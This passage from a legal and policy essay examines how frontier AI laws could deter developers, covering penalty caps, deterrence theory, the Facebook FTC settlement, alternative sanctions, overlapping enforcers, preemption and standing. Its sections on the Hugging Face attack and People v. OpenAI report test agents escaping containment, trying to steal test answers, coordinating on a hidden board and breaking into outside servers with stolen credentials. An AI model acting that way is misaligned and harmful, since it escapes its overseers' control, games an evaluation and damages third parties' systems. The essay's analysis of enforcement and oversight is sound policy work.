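| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole episode | 1 | $1 million |
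| Each model | 3 | $3 million |
| Each missed check | 78 | $78 million |
| Each day | 182 | $182 million |
| Each day for each model | 546 | $546 million |

The method of counting changes the maximum by a factor of more than 500, but none of these methods reaches $2 billion.

The developer would have a good argument against counting violations by the day. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4* shows that a neighbouring California AI statute makes each day of a breach a separate violation, at $5,000 each, so the legislature knew how to write such a rule and left it out of SB 53. The Attorney General could reply that each missed check is itself a breach of the framework, and that courts must construe SB 53 liberally. Counting each missed check seems the most defensible reading because it follows what the company promised, but it would reward a company for promising fewer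 checks.

California courts have counted large numbers of violations in single cases under other laws. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on $1,250 for each of some 240,000 deceptive communications. A court is unlikely to impose $1 million for each of so many violations of SB 53, but it could find many violations and set a low amount for each, since the Act makes the amount depend on severity.

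The maximum penalty in New York and Illinois is also uncertain because neither state's penalty section defines a later violation. If a developer breaks the law ten times before anyone sues, an attorney general could argue for $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other nine, or $28 million in total. The developer would answer that the higher maximum applies only after a court has found an earlier violation, which would reduce the total to $10 million.

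### The EU's percentage

A fine based on turnover grows with the company and largely avoids these disputes. The EU maximum is $1.5 billion on an assumed turnover of $50 billion, or about 11 days of revenue. That is $500 million short of the $2 billion in the example. The maximum fine would be enough if p were at least one in three, or if turnover were about $67 billion.

The weak point is that the maximum fine depends on revenue in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was roughly $4.6 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic revenue jumps to US$16.8 billion in Q3 before IPO*. A fine in 2026 could therefore be at most about $138 million, which was less than one day's revenue by the third quarter. If courts read the phrase as they do in EU competition law, the year before the decision counts. The maximum for Anthropic would then rise to at least $1 billion in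 2027, because its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion. This would give the Commission an incentive to delay a fine when it ought to act quickly. A legislature could avoid this by basing the maximum on the latest four quarters instead.

These are also maximums, not expected fines. The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate to the breach.

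### When money stops working

In "No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick" (1981), the law professor John Coffee described the *deterrence trap*. A company can't pay more than it has, so if the fine needed for deterrence exceeds its wealth, no fine is large enough. In his example, a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime. If its chance of getting caught is below 10 percent, the necessary fine is more than $10 million. Courts will usually stop well short of a ruinous fine, because it would also hurt employees, customers and lenders who did nothing wrong.

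The trap does not convincingly justify small fines for the largest frontier developers. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and a $2 billion fine would be 0.16 percent of that. But OpenAI has less spare cash than its valuation suggests. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* puts its operating loss at $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so its investors would in effect pay the fine. Anthropic has spending commitments of about $895 billion, almost all for computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). A fine that endangered those payments would also hurt Anthropic's suppliers, who would probably lobby against it.

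The trap becomes serious when the potential gain is larger. If a developer expects to gain $100 billion from being first to some capability and p is one in ten, the fine needed to deter it is $1 trillion, which no government would impose. The trap can also be serious for a smaller developer with $600 million in revenue and little cash.

Coffee proposed an *equity fine*, which a company pays in newly issued shares instead of money. The cost falls on shareholders, while the company keeps the cash it needs for wages and suppliers. The state should sell the shares soon or hand them to a fund for victims, because otherwise it would profit from the success of a company it has to police.

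The economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company that can cause more harm than it can pay for will take too little care, because it ignores the harm beyond its assets. Suppose an AI system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, but a developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most that amount, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. It would refuse to spend $500 million on a precaution that removed the danger, even though this would prevent four times as much expected harm. The amount it could actually pay is probably even smaller, because much of its value would vanish after such a disaster.

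Fines and damages after a catastrophe therefore can't give a developer enough reason to prevent one. Shavell discussed requiring companies to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets, but no insurer could cover $20 trillion. It is better to penalize the developer for skipping a precaution, before anything goes wrong. If an audit is certain to reveal that the developer skipped the $500 million precaution, a fine slightly above $500 million is enough, and the developer can pay it.

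### The Facebook settlement

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has tried a fine of this size on a large technology company. In 2011 it accused Facebook, now Meta, of deceiving users about privacy, for instance by letting their friends' apps collect data they had restricted. The case ended with an order, made final in 2012, that required Facebook to tell the truth about privacy, obtain consent before overriding users' settings, run a privacy programme and hire an outside assessor every two years for 20 years. Facebook paid nothing, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but breaking the order would bring civil penalties.

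In March 2018 newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on Facebook users. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected, most of whom had never installed the quiz app that collected the data. The FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by continuing to share friends' data against their settings, doing little to screen app developers, and misleading tens of millions of users about facial recognition.

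Facebook settled in July 2019 for $5 billion, about 9 percent of its revenue and 23 percent of its profit in 2018. The new order also created a privacy committee of independent directors. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had to certify compliance every quarter, with civil and criminal penalties for a false certification.

If p was one in four, $5 billion could deter a gain of up to $1.25 billion. Facebook's profits from 2012 to 2018 were about $56 billion, so the fine was large enough only if the violations produced no more than about 2 percent of those profits. Nobody has published a good estimate of that share.

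The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. Rohit Chopra, who dissented, thought Facebook had probably gained more than it paid. He also objected that the order left Facebook's advertising business intact and shielded the company and its executives from claims over past violations, including ones the FTC didn't know about. Rebecca Slaughter, the other dissenter, would have sued both Facebook and Zuckerberg. The majority answered that the FTC would probably have won less after years of litigation.

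The law at the time allowed up to $42,530 per violation. With one violation for each of 87 million users, the maximum would have been $3.7 trillion, several times what Facebook was worth. A maximum that large gives the enforcer some bargaining power but does little to determine the right amount, so the two sides negotiated a figure. SB 53 could lead to similar bargaining over much smaller sums.

Facebook's shares rose almost 2 percent on the day the $5 billion figure leaked. Critics took this as proof that the fine was too small, but the evidence is weak because the company had already warned investors to expect a penalty of up to $5 billion, and they may have been relieved that the matter was ending. Shareholders later sued the directors, alleging in part that they had overpaid to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The defendants settled during the trial in July 2025.

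The order's other terms may have mattered more than the money. Under the 2012 order, Facebook chose and paid the assessor, who found its privacy controls effective for a period when Cambridge Analytica already had the data from the quiz app. The 2019 order let the FTC approve and remove the assessor, and required the assessor to gather evidence independently. In 2023 the agency accused Meta of breaking this order too, partly because the new assessor had found gaps in the privacy programme. It proposed to bar the company from profiting from minors' data, and Meta challenged the proposal in court. The $5 billion penalty had evidently not ended the dispute, but the more independent assessor had made problems easier to find.

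### Sanctions other than fines

The table compares six alternatives. The ratings are judgements, and each depends on how a law sets up the sanction.

| Sanction | Speed | Can the enforcer undo it? | Harm to others | Exposure to political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgorgement of profits | Slow, because a court must calculate them | Yes, by repaying the money | Low | Medium |
| Deletion of a model | Slow to win, quick to carry out | No, once every copy is gone | High if customers use the model | High |
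| Halt to training or deployment | Days, with a temporary order | Mostly, though a lost lead may not return | Low before release, high afterwards | High |
| Outside monitor | Weeks or months | Yes | Low | Medium |
| Exclusion from public contracts | Weeks, for a suspension | Yes, for future contracts | Medium, because agencies lose a supplier | Very high |
| Personal liability of executives | Often years | Fines yes, prison no | Low | High |

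*Disgorgement* makes a company give up the profits of a violation. It doesn't meet the deterrence condition by itself, because a company with a one-in-four chance of losing a $500 million gain still expects to keep $375 million. It also requires a profit that a court can measure, and OpenAI's operating losses exceed its revenue. The benefit of skipping a test may be a higher valuation or an earlier release, and neither shows up as profit. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC's main power to seek injunctions doesn't allow it to recover such money.

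Deleting a model removes the product of the violation. The FTC has obtained deletion in settlements with small companies. In 2021, the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models built from users' photos without proper consent. Deletion suits a model built from data the developer had no right to use. It is less suited to a late incident report, because it would destroy something valuable over a failure unrelated to how the developer made the model. It also can't reach copies others have already downloaded. If the danger might be fixable, a court could instead order the developer to lock the weights away under outside supervision, which would leave room to correct a mistake.

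A halt to training or deployment is the most promising sanction for a company in a race. Becker's condition, that the penalty multiplied by the probability of punishment (p) must at least equal the gain from the violation, applies to time as well as money. If skipping tests saves two months and p is one in four, the halt would have to last eight months to remove the expected advantage. Such a long halt would be harsh for a first violation, which is another reason to raise p.

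Halting a service that people already use is very expensive. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic would lose $2 billion in 11 days. More than 11,900 customers had each paid it at least $100,000 over the previous year, and some of them could not quickly replace the service. Courts should therefore prefer to halt the next training run or release rather than existing services, unless the danger comes from those services.

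Political pressure is likely to be strongest over a halt, because a company can tell officials that every week of delay helps China. A legislature could reduce this pressure by leaving officials fewer decisions for the company to lobby over. A court could decide whether to order the halt, using published criteria, and the halt could end automatically when outside experts confirm the repair.

Outside monitors do little to punish a company, but they raise the probability p that future violations are detected, which reduces the fine needed for deterrence. The two Facebook assessors illustrate how much a monitor's effectiveness depends on who can choose and dismiss the monitor. A monitor also needs access to internal systems and the right to report directly to the enforcer.

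Exclusion from public contracts worked quickly against BP. The US Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP from new federal contracts in November 2012, after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and lifted the suspension in March 2014. Existing contracts continued, and BP was an important fuel supplier to the military. An agency that relies on a developer's models would be similarly tempted to make exceptions. Officials can also misuse exclusion against a company that has annoyed them over something unrelated. US federal rules permit exclusion only to protect the government, not to punish, and a frontier AI law should also require a hearing and a fixed end date.

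Personal liability can deter when company fines do not, because an executive may fear prison or a ban from office even if the company could easily pay. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 over rats in a food warehouse because he had the authority to fix the problem and had not done so. Companies today often reimburse executives for such costs or insure them, so a ban from office would usually deter more than a modest fine.

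Companies can also shift the blame downwards. Braithwaite found in the 1980s that some drug companies had a "vice-president responsible for going to jail". A law can prevent this by requiring the chief executive to sign certain statements, as the Facebook order did. The penalty sections of the three state Acts apply only to the company, and the EU's fines for model providers don't apply to executives either.

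### Would severe sanctions discourage disclosure?

The most serious objection to such severe sanctions is that a company facing ruin has a strong incentive to hide evidence. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), the law professor Jennifer Arlen argued that the company may also stop looking for violations, because its own investigations help the government prove them. The danger is real for frontier AI, where often only the developer can see what a model did.

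Even small penalties can discourage reporting, as SB 53 shows. If a developer finds that it caused a critical safety incident by breaking its own framework, reporting the incident exposes it to a penalty of up to $1 million for the breach. Staying silent exposes it to up to $2 million, for the breach and the missing report, but if the chance of being penalized is one in four, the expected penalty is at most $500,000. Silence is therefore cheaper unless the developer can count on leniency for reporting. A court could be lenient, since the amount depends on severity, but the Act does not require it to be.

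Louis Kaplow and Shavell showed how to solve this in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). The penalty for a company that reports its own violation should be slightly below what it would expect to pay if it stayed silent. If the gain is again $500 million, the full penalty is raised to $2.2 billion and p is one in four, a silent company expects to pay $550 million. If a company that reports pays $525 million, reporting is cheaper than silence. The violation still costs more than it gained, so the large discount from $2.2 billion doesn't weaken deterrence.

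The enforcer can waive the entire penalty for an accident that brought the developer no gain, much as the aviation reporting programmes described by Reiss waive most sanctions. To qualify, the developer should have to report the accident promptly and completely and repair the problem. The waiver shouldn't cover deliberate or repeated violations. The enforcer should publish these terms in advance, because a company that is unsure of getting leniency may not ask for it.

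Concealment needs a separate, heavy penalty. The EU AI Act has one for misleading answers to formal requests, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The three states, however, cap the penalty for failing to file a report at the same level as the penalty for the breach the report would have revealed.

Reporting deadlines are harder to enforce against a developer that avoids learning about incidents. California's 15-day deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so it may never begin for a developer that doesn't investigate. New York's 72-hour deadline is better because it can also begin when the developer learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. But a developer with poor monitoring could still avoid learning those facts. A law could close this gap by requiring a minimum level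 of monitoring and penalising developers that lack it, even if no incident occurs.

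## Several public enforcers instead of one

A large penalty won't deter developers if the only office that can seek it chooses not to. Under SB 53, only California's Attorney General can seek penalties, so a developer that persuaded the Attorney General not to seek them would avoid them. A legislature can reduce this risk by letting several public enforcers act against the same conduct, each without the others' permission.

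### Why overlap makes capture harder

A company has to spend money and effort on each enforcer it wants to influence. Suppose a developer would gain $20 million by breaking a rule, and keeping one enforcer passive would cost $6 million in lobbying and campaign donations. The developer would come out $14 million ahead if there were only one enforcer, but with four it would have to spend $24 million, more than it would gain from the violation.

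This works only if each enforcer can act alone. If all four must agree before anyone sues, the developer needs to win over just one of them, and it can pick whichever is easiest. Even when enforcers can act alone, some kinds of influence take about as much work to use on many of them as on one. For example, a developer can write its argument that regulation helps China once and send it to all four.

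The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort described another advantage in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999). In their model, two agencies each hold only part of the information about a firm, so neither has enough discretion to do the firm a large favour.

Enforcers also answer to different voters and depend on different budgets. California's state finances depend heavily on AI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites an August report that California attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026. Half was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a state deficit into a surplus. Florida's attorney general has much less to lose than California's if a frontier developer cuts back.

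If each of n enforcers has a chance q of acting on a violation, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The table uses q = 30 percent. Its last column assumes that half of all violations stay hidden from every enforcer and that each enforcer acts on 60 percent of the rest.

| Enforcers | Chance that one acts, if decisions are independent | The same, if half of violations stay hidden |
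|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |

Deterring a violation worth $500 million to a developer takes a penalty of about $1.7 billion with one enforcer, but $760 million with three independent ones. If half of violations stay hidden from every enforcer, three enforcers lower the required penalty only to about $1.1 billion, and adding more barely lowers it further. Extra enforcers are therefore a poor substitute for audits and incident reports.

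When one enforcer files a public complaint, journalists and voters also have a reason to ask why another official with the same powers and facts has done nothing. But overlap can also encourage waiting, because a case against a frontier developer is expensive and each office may hope that another will pay for it. The political scientist Michael Ting modelled this problem in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) and found that extra agencies help most when the agencies' goals differ from the legislature's, and less when even one agency's goals are close to the legislature's. If he is right, overlap is more valuable where capture is likely.

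### What overlap costs

Each additional enforcer may ask for the same records. OpenAI (2025) wrote to Governor Newsom urging California to avoid "duplication and inconsistencies" between its rules and those of similar democracies. The legal bill matters little to a company of OpenAI's size, though it could matter to a smaller developer. Engineers' time is a bigger concern, since those who can explain a containment failure to five offices are probably the ones who have to fix it. Enforcers can limit the waste by sharing one set of documents.

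Conflicting orders are harder to deal with. One court might allow a developer to test agents with internet access under supervision while a court in another state forbids it. A developer trains a model once for the whole country, so it would have to follow the stricter order everywhere, even though voters in the other states had no say in it. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that regulation belongs at the federal level. The risk of conflict is a strong argument for one set of rules, though not necessarily for one enforcer.

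More enforcers also mean more chances for a political prosecution. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and many attorneys general later run for governor. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He presented this as consumer protection, but he was using an investigation to contest an opinion about a politician. A judge can throw out a weak lawsuit, but the company has to deal with the investigation first. A legislature can reduce the risk by letting a company challenge a demand in court quickly, before it hands anything over.

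### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, experimental AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. According to Mission Local, the agents had exploited a software flaw during an internal test to reach the internet, and were in effect trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found a hidden message board, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

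OpenAI allowed two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess its safeguards or how well it had responded. Their report covers what the agents did but does not establish what OpenAI's managers knew and when. A public enforcer can ask that sort of question under threat of a court order.

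### People v. OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls the suit the first by a state specifically over the cyberattacks.

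The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models while training and testing them, yet assured the public that such tests took place under strict control and constant oversight. The state claims that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. The complaint also describes similar intrusions that came to light later, including into foreign government databases with health information, and an attack in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

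The state has yet to prove any of this. The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Bonta spoke of "80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

Bonta also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of and answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is true, the suit itself is an escalation, because the state can now ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce documents and can question its staff under oath.

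OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. He cited detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misbehaviour by agents. His reply does not directly contradict the stonewalling allegation, since a company can publish a lot and still withhold the records an investigator wants.

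Pusateri also objected that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. This is probably a weak defence in court, because an enforcer has to start with someone and OpenAI's agents carried out the best-known attack. It is a better policy argument, because Anthropic and Meta have disclosed intrusions too, and an order against OpenAI alone would slow one company while its rivals carried on.

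California makes two claims. The first is under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state cites OpenAI's allegedly misleading statements about safety and its agents' unauthorised access to other people's systems. The second is *public nuisance*, an old legal category for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

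The nuisance claim is riskier. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint makers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers. Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend public nuisance law to opioid marketing. California's precedent helps Bonta, but it concerned lead that was already in people's houses, whereas much of his case concerns attacks that might still happen.

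Bonta wants injunctions, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, disgorgement of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together. If it counted each misleading statement to each user, a single statement made to a million users would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion per defendant, though a court would be unlikely to award that much.

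The injunction is therefore the most important remedy. It would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Such an order could also cover models that OpenAI uses only internally, for which the dedicated AI laws have the weakest sanctions.

By late November no court had ruled on either claim. On 22 November Bonta repeated in his newsletter the allegation that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

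### Why the state relied on older laws

The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53, and the state does not seek that Act's penalties in either of its two claims. It asks for $2,500 per violation instead of up to $1 million. A breach of SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice.

SB 53's reporting rules were too narrow to cover the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The Act's definition of an incident mostly requires physical harm or a catastrophe, and its clause on deceptive models excludes evaluations such as the one OpenAI was running.

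The duty to follow a published safety framework might have been more useful, because the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. But SB 53 makes only the published framework binding, and internal policies may contain promises that the framework leaves out.

Two allegations by watchdogs fit the Act better. In February, Nolan (2026) reported a claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a second claim, by the Midas Project, that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments on loss of control but had not done so. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the Act at all.

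A dedicated statute can set duties in advance and bring information to the state before anyone is hurt. But its drafters have to guess what will go wrong, and companies can lobby over each definition. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, describes late amendments that narrowed SB 53's incident rules. Those amendments did not affect the Unfair Competition Law, because SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws. A legislature that made its AI statute the only remedy would lose that protection.

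OpenAI has since asked California to widen SB 53. Its proposal would make developers monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI defines these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls *and* compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would probably cover the Hugging Face attack. It might not cover agents that take over a public website without reading anything secret, but replacing "and" with "or" would close that gap. It would not cover the alleged attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

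### Other enforcers against OpenAI

Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, mainly over ChatGPT. The suit makes ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing serious risks and marketing the product to children. At least eight states had sued over harm from ChatGPT by the time California filed its case, the Associated Press reports.

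Uthmeier later went further and asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Florida is asking a court for something like the outside scrutiny that California's legislature dropped from SB 53. Uthmeier is a Republican and Bonta a Democrat, which supports the premise that enforcers who answer to different voters are hard to influence all at once. But the request illustrates the problem of conflicting orders, since a Florida judge could end up supervising research in San Francisco.

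Enforcers sometimes coordinate without a law requiring it. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, jointly pressed the company's board on safety. Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter* notes that they had leverage because OpenAI's plan to restructure was subject to their review. In October both let the restructuring go ahead on conditions, including that a safety committee keep its power to halt the release of a model.

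At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has mostly demanded information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they check companion chatbots for harm to children. The FTC can issue such orders without suspecting a violation. Its wider investigation of leading AI companies began later and could lead to a case, but the states have been quicker to sue.

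### Europe's experience with one lead enforcer

The European Union tried the opposite design in its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Every member state has a data protection authority, but under the *one-stop shop* rule, the lead authority for a company that operates across borders is the one in the country where it has its main EU establishment. Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok all have their main EU establishments in Ireland, so an Austrian's complaint about Facebook, filed in Vienna, goes to the Irish Data Protection Commission.

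The Irish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the Irish authority rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board, in which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute by vote. The Irish authority must then follow the Board's ruling in its final decision.

Four complaints by the privacy group noyb allow an unusually good comparison of the French and Irish regulators. On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, noyb accused Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp of forcing users to consent. The French regulator concluded that Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions, so the one-stop shop did not apply. It fined Google €50 million in January 2019, after less than eight months. The complaints about the other three services, all owned by what is now Meta, went to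 the Irish regulator. The decisions on Facebook and Instagram took more than four and a half years.

The comparison is imperfect because the Facebook case depended on a disputed legal question, whether a contract with users could justify personalised advertising, and the disagreement between authorities took up some of the time. But such a large difference is hard to explain by the legal question alone.

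The other authorities repeatedly found Ireland's drafts too lenient:

| Case | Ireland's draft | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, information for users | Fine of €30–50 million | €225 million, September 2021 |
| Facebook, legal basis for advertising | Fine of €28–36 million; reliance on a contract accepted | €210 million, January 2023; reliance on a contract rejected |
| Facebook, data transfers to the United States | Order to suspend transfers, no fine | The same order and €1.2 billion, May 2023 |

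These decisions do not prove that Meta captured the Irish authority. Ireland earns a great deal of tax from the technology companies it hosts, which gives it a motive for leniency. But the authority also had few staff in the early years, and it has said that careful procedure protects its decisions on appeal. Its later record is tougher. In May 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million, and no other authority objected to the draft. The Irish authority may have been tougher partly because it feared another defeat at the Board, which would fit the idea that enforcers hold one another to account.

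The most direct challenge came from Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU. In July 2023 its authority used an emergency power to ban Meta for three months from showing Norwegian users personalised advertising without their consent. In October the Board extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area, so a small authority with no large technology company to protect had forced a decision on the lead authority.

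The Board's power has also grown. After the Facebook ruling, it told Ireland to open a further investigation, and Ireland sued to annul the instruction. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in January 2025, so the other authorities can make a lead authority investigate matters it had left out.

In 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up these cases. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to present a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. Simpler cases should take 12 months. The lead authority must also tell the other authorities early what it sees as the main issues. The rules apply from April 2027, so their effect is not yet known. They keep the one-stop shop and deal mainly with delay. A lead authority could still meet every deadline with a weak draft, and the remedy would remain the Board.

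The EU has made the Commission the enforcer for general-purpose AI models. A developer therefore can't choose its enforcer by choosing where to put its European headquarters, but no national authority can step in if the Commission hesitates.

### How preemption removes enforcers

*Preemption* is the displacement of state law by federal law. It changes the calculation at the start of this section because developers can lobby for a single act of Congress that permanently removes all four enforcers, instead of having to influence four offices again for each violation. Developers may also want preemption in good faith, since a national standard would prevent conflicting orders.

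Congress can preempt state law by saying so in a statute. Courts will also set aside a state law if a company can't obey both it and federal law, if it obstructs the purpose of a federal law, or if Congress has left no room for state law in that field. A president can't preempt state law by executive order, so Trump's order of 11 December 2025 worked indirectly. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. It also asked two federal commissions to consider steps that could override state rules.

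The order also called for a bill, but Congress had already shown little support for one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a multi-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. The California Attorney General had written to congressional leaders to oppose the ban, which was originally set to last ten years. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a national law that would stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep their general powers to protect consumers and children.

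No such law has followed. SB 53 remains in force, and the New York and Illinois Acts are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. OpenAI now treats state laws as a possible basis for a "national standard", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Companies have also gone to court, though not always on preemption grounds. xAI is challenging AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data. MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026) reports that xAI objects on free speech and vagueness grounds. A broad free speech ruling for xAI could do as much damage as preemption, because SB 53 also consists largely of disclosure duties. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined another xAI lawsuit, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

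If Congress does act, the survival of cases like *People v. OpenAI* will depend on the wording. A clause that displaces state laws "regulating AI models" would override SB 53 but might spare the Unfair Competition Law, which applies to every business. A clause that displaces any state "requirement" on AI development could override both. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court read "requirements" in a federal law on medical devices to include duties under general state law, which blocked an injured patient's suit.

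Congress could also adopt one standard and keep several enforcers. The federal law on children's online privacy does this by letting state attorneys general sue in federal court over breaches of the FTC's rule. A state must normally notify the FTC first, and can't sue the same defendant over the same rule while an FTC case is pending. That prevents duplicate suits, but a lenient federal agency could shield a company by filing a weak case and settling it slowly. A frontier AI law should therefore let states join the federal case and object to a settlement, and let them proceed alone if the agency has done nothing by a fixed date.

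## Standing: who a court will hear

If public enforcers don't act against a frontier developer, a private person or group might sue instead. A judge will ask whether this plaintiff may bring the case before looking at what the developer did.

### Why a right to sue is not enough

*Standing* is the connection to a dispute that a person must show before a court will hear the claim. In US federal courts, this requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which lets those courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". A plaintiff in federal court also needs a private right of action, which a legislature grants by statute.

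The news sites Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI under a copyright statute that forbids removing details such as an author's name. The statute lets injured people sue, but in November 2024 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, dismissed the case for lack of standing. She found that the sites had not shown concrete harm from the use of their articles as training data, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI scores key legal victory as judge throws out copyright case*. She also refused an injunction, and JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets’ copyright suit against OpenAI* (2024) reports that she saw no "substantial risk" of ChatGPT reproducing the articles word for word.

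Conversely, if a developer ignores its own safety framework and its model wrecks another company's servers, that company has an obvious injury but no right to sue under SB 53. It would need another legal ground, such as negligence.

A legislature can fill that gap. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that would let people sue over catastrophic harm from frontier AI, including in class actions, for six years after they discover the injury. Tennessee already lets people sue over AI copies of their voice or likeness. But Stortz, Callen and Love found in *Litigation Minute* in 2024 that most states with laws on generative AI had left enforcement to state agencies. A legislature also cannot create standing in federal court merely by writing that anyone may sue. The Supreme Court distinguishes a breach of a person's legal rights from a concrete harm to that person, as Shams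 explains in a New York University law journal.

### The federal test

The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A plaintiff must show:

1. **Injury in fact.** The harm is concrete, affects the plaintiff personally, and has either happened or is imminent.
2. **Causation.** The harm is traceable to the defendant's conduct, not to the independent choice of someone outside the case.
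3. **Redressability.** A favourable ruling is likely to remedy the harm.

The case concerned federal agencies' duty to consult before funding projects that might threaten endangered species. In 1986 the government dropped this duty for projects abroad, and a conservation group sued. One of its members had travelled to Egypt and hoped to return to see the Nile crocodile. Another had visited Sri Lanka and hoped to see elephants and leopards there. Asked when she would go back, she said that there was a civil war and that she didn't know, but that it would not be the next year.

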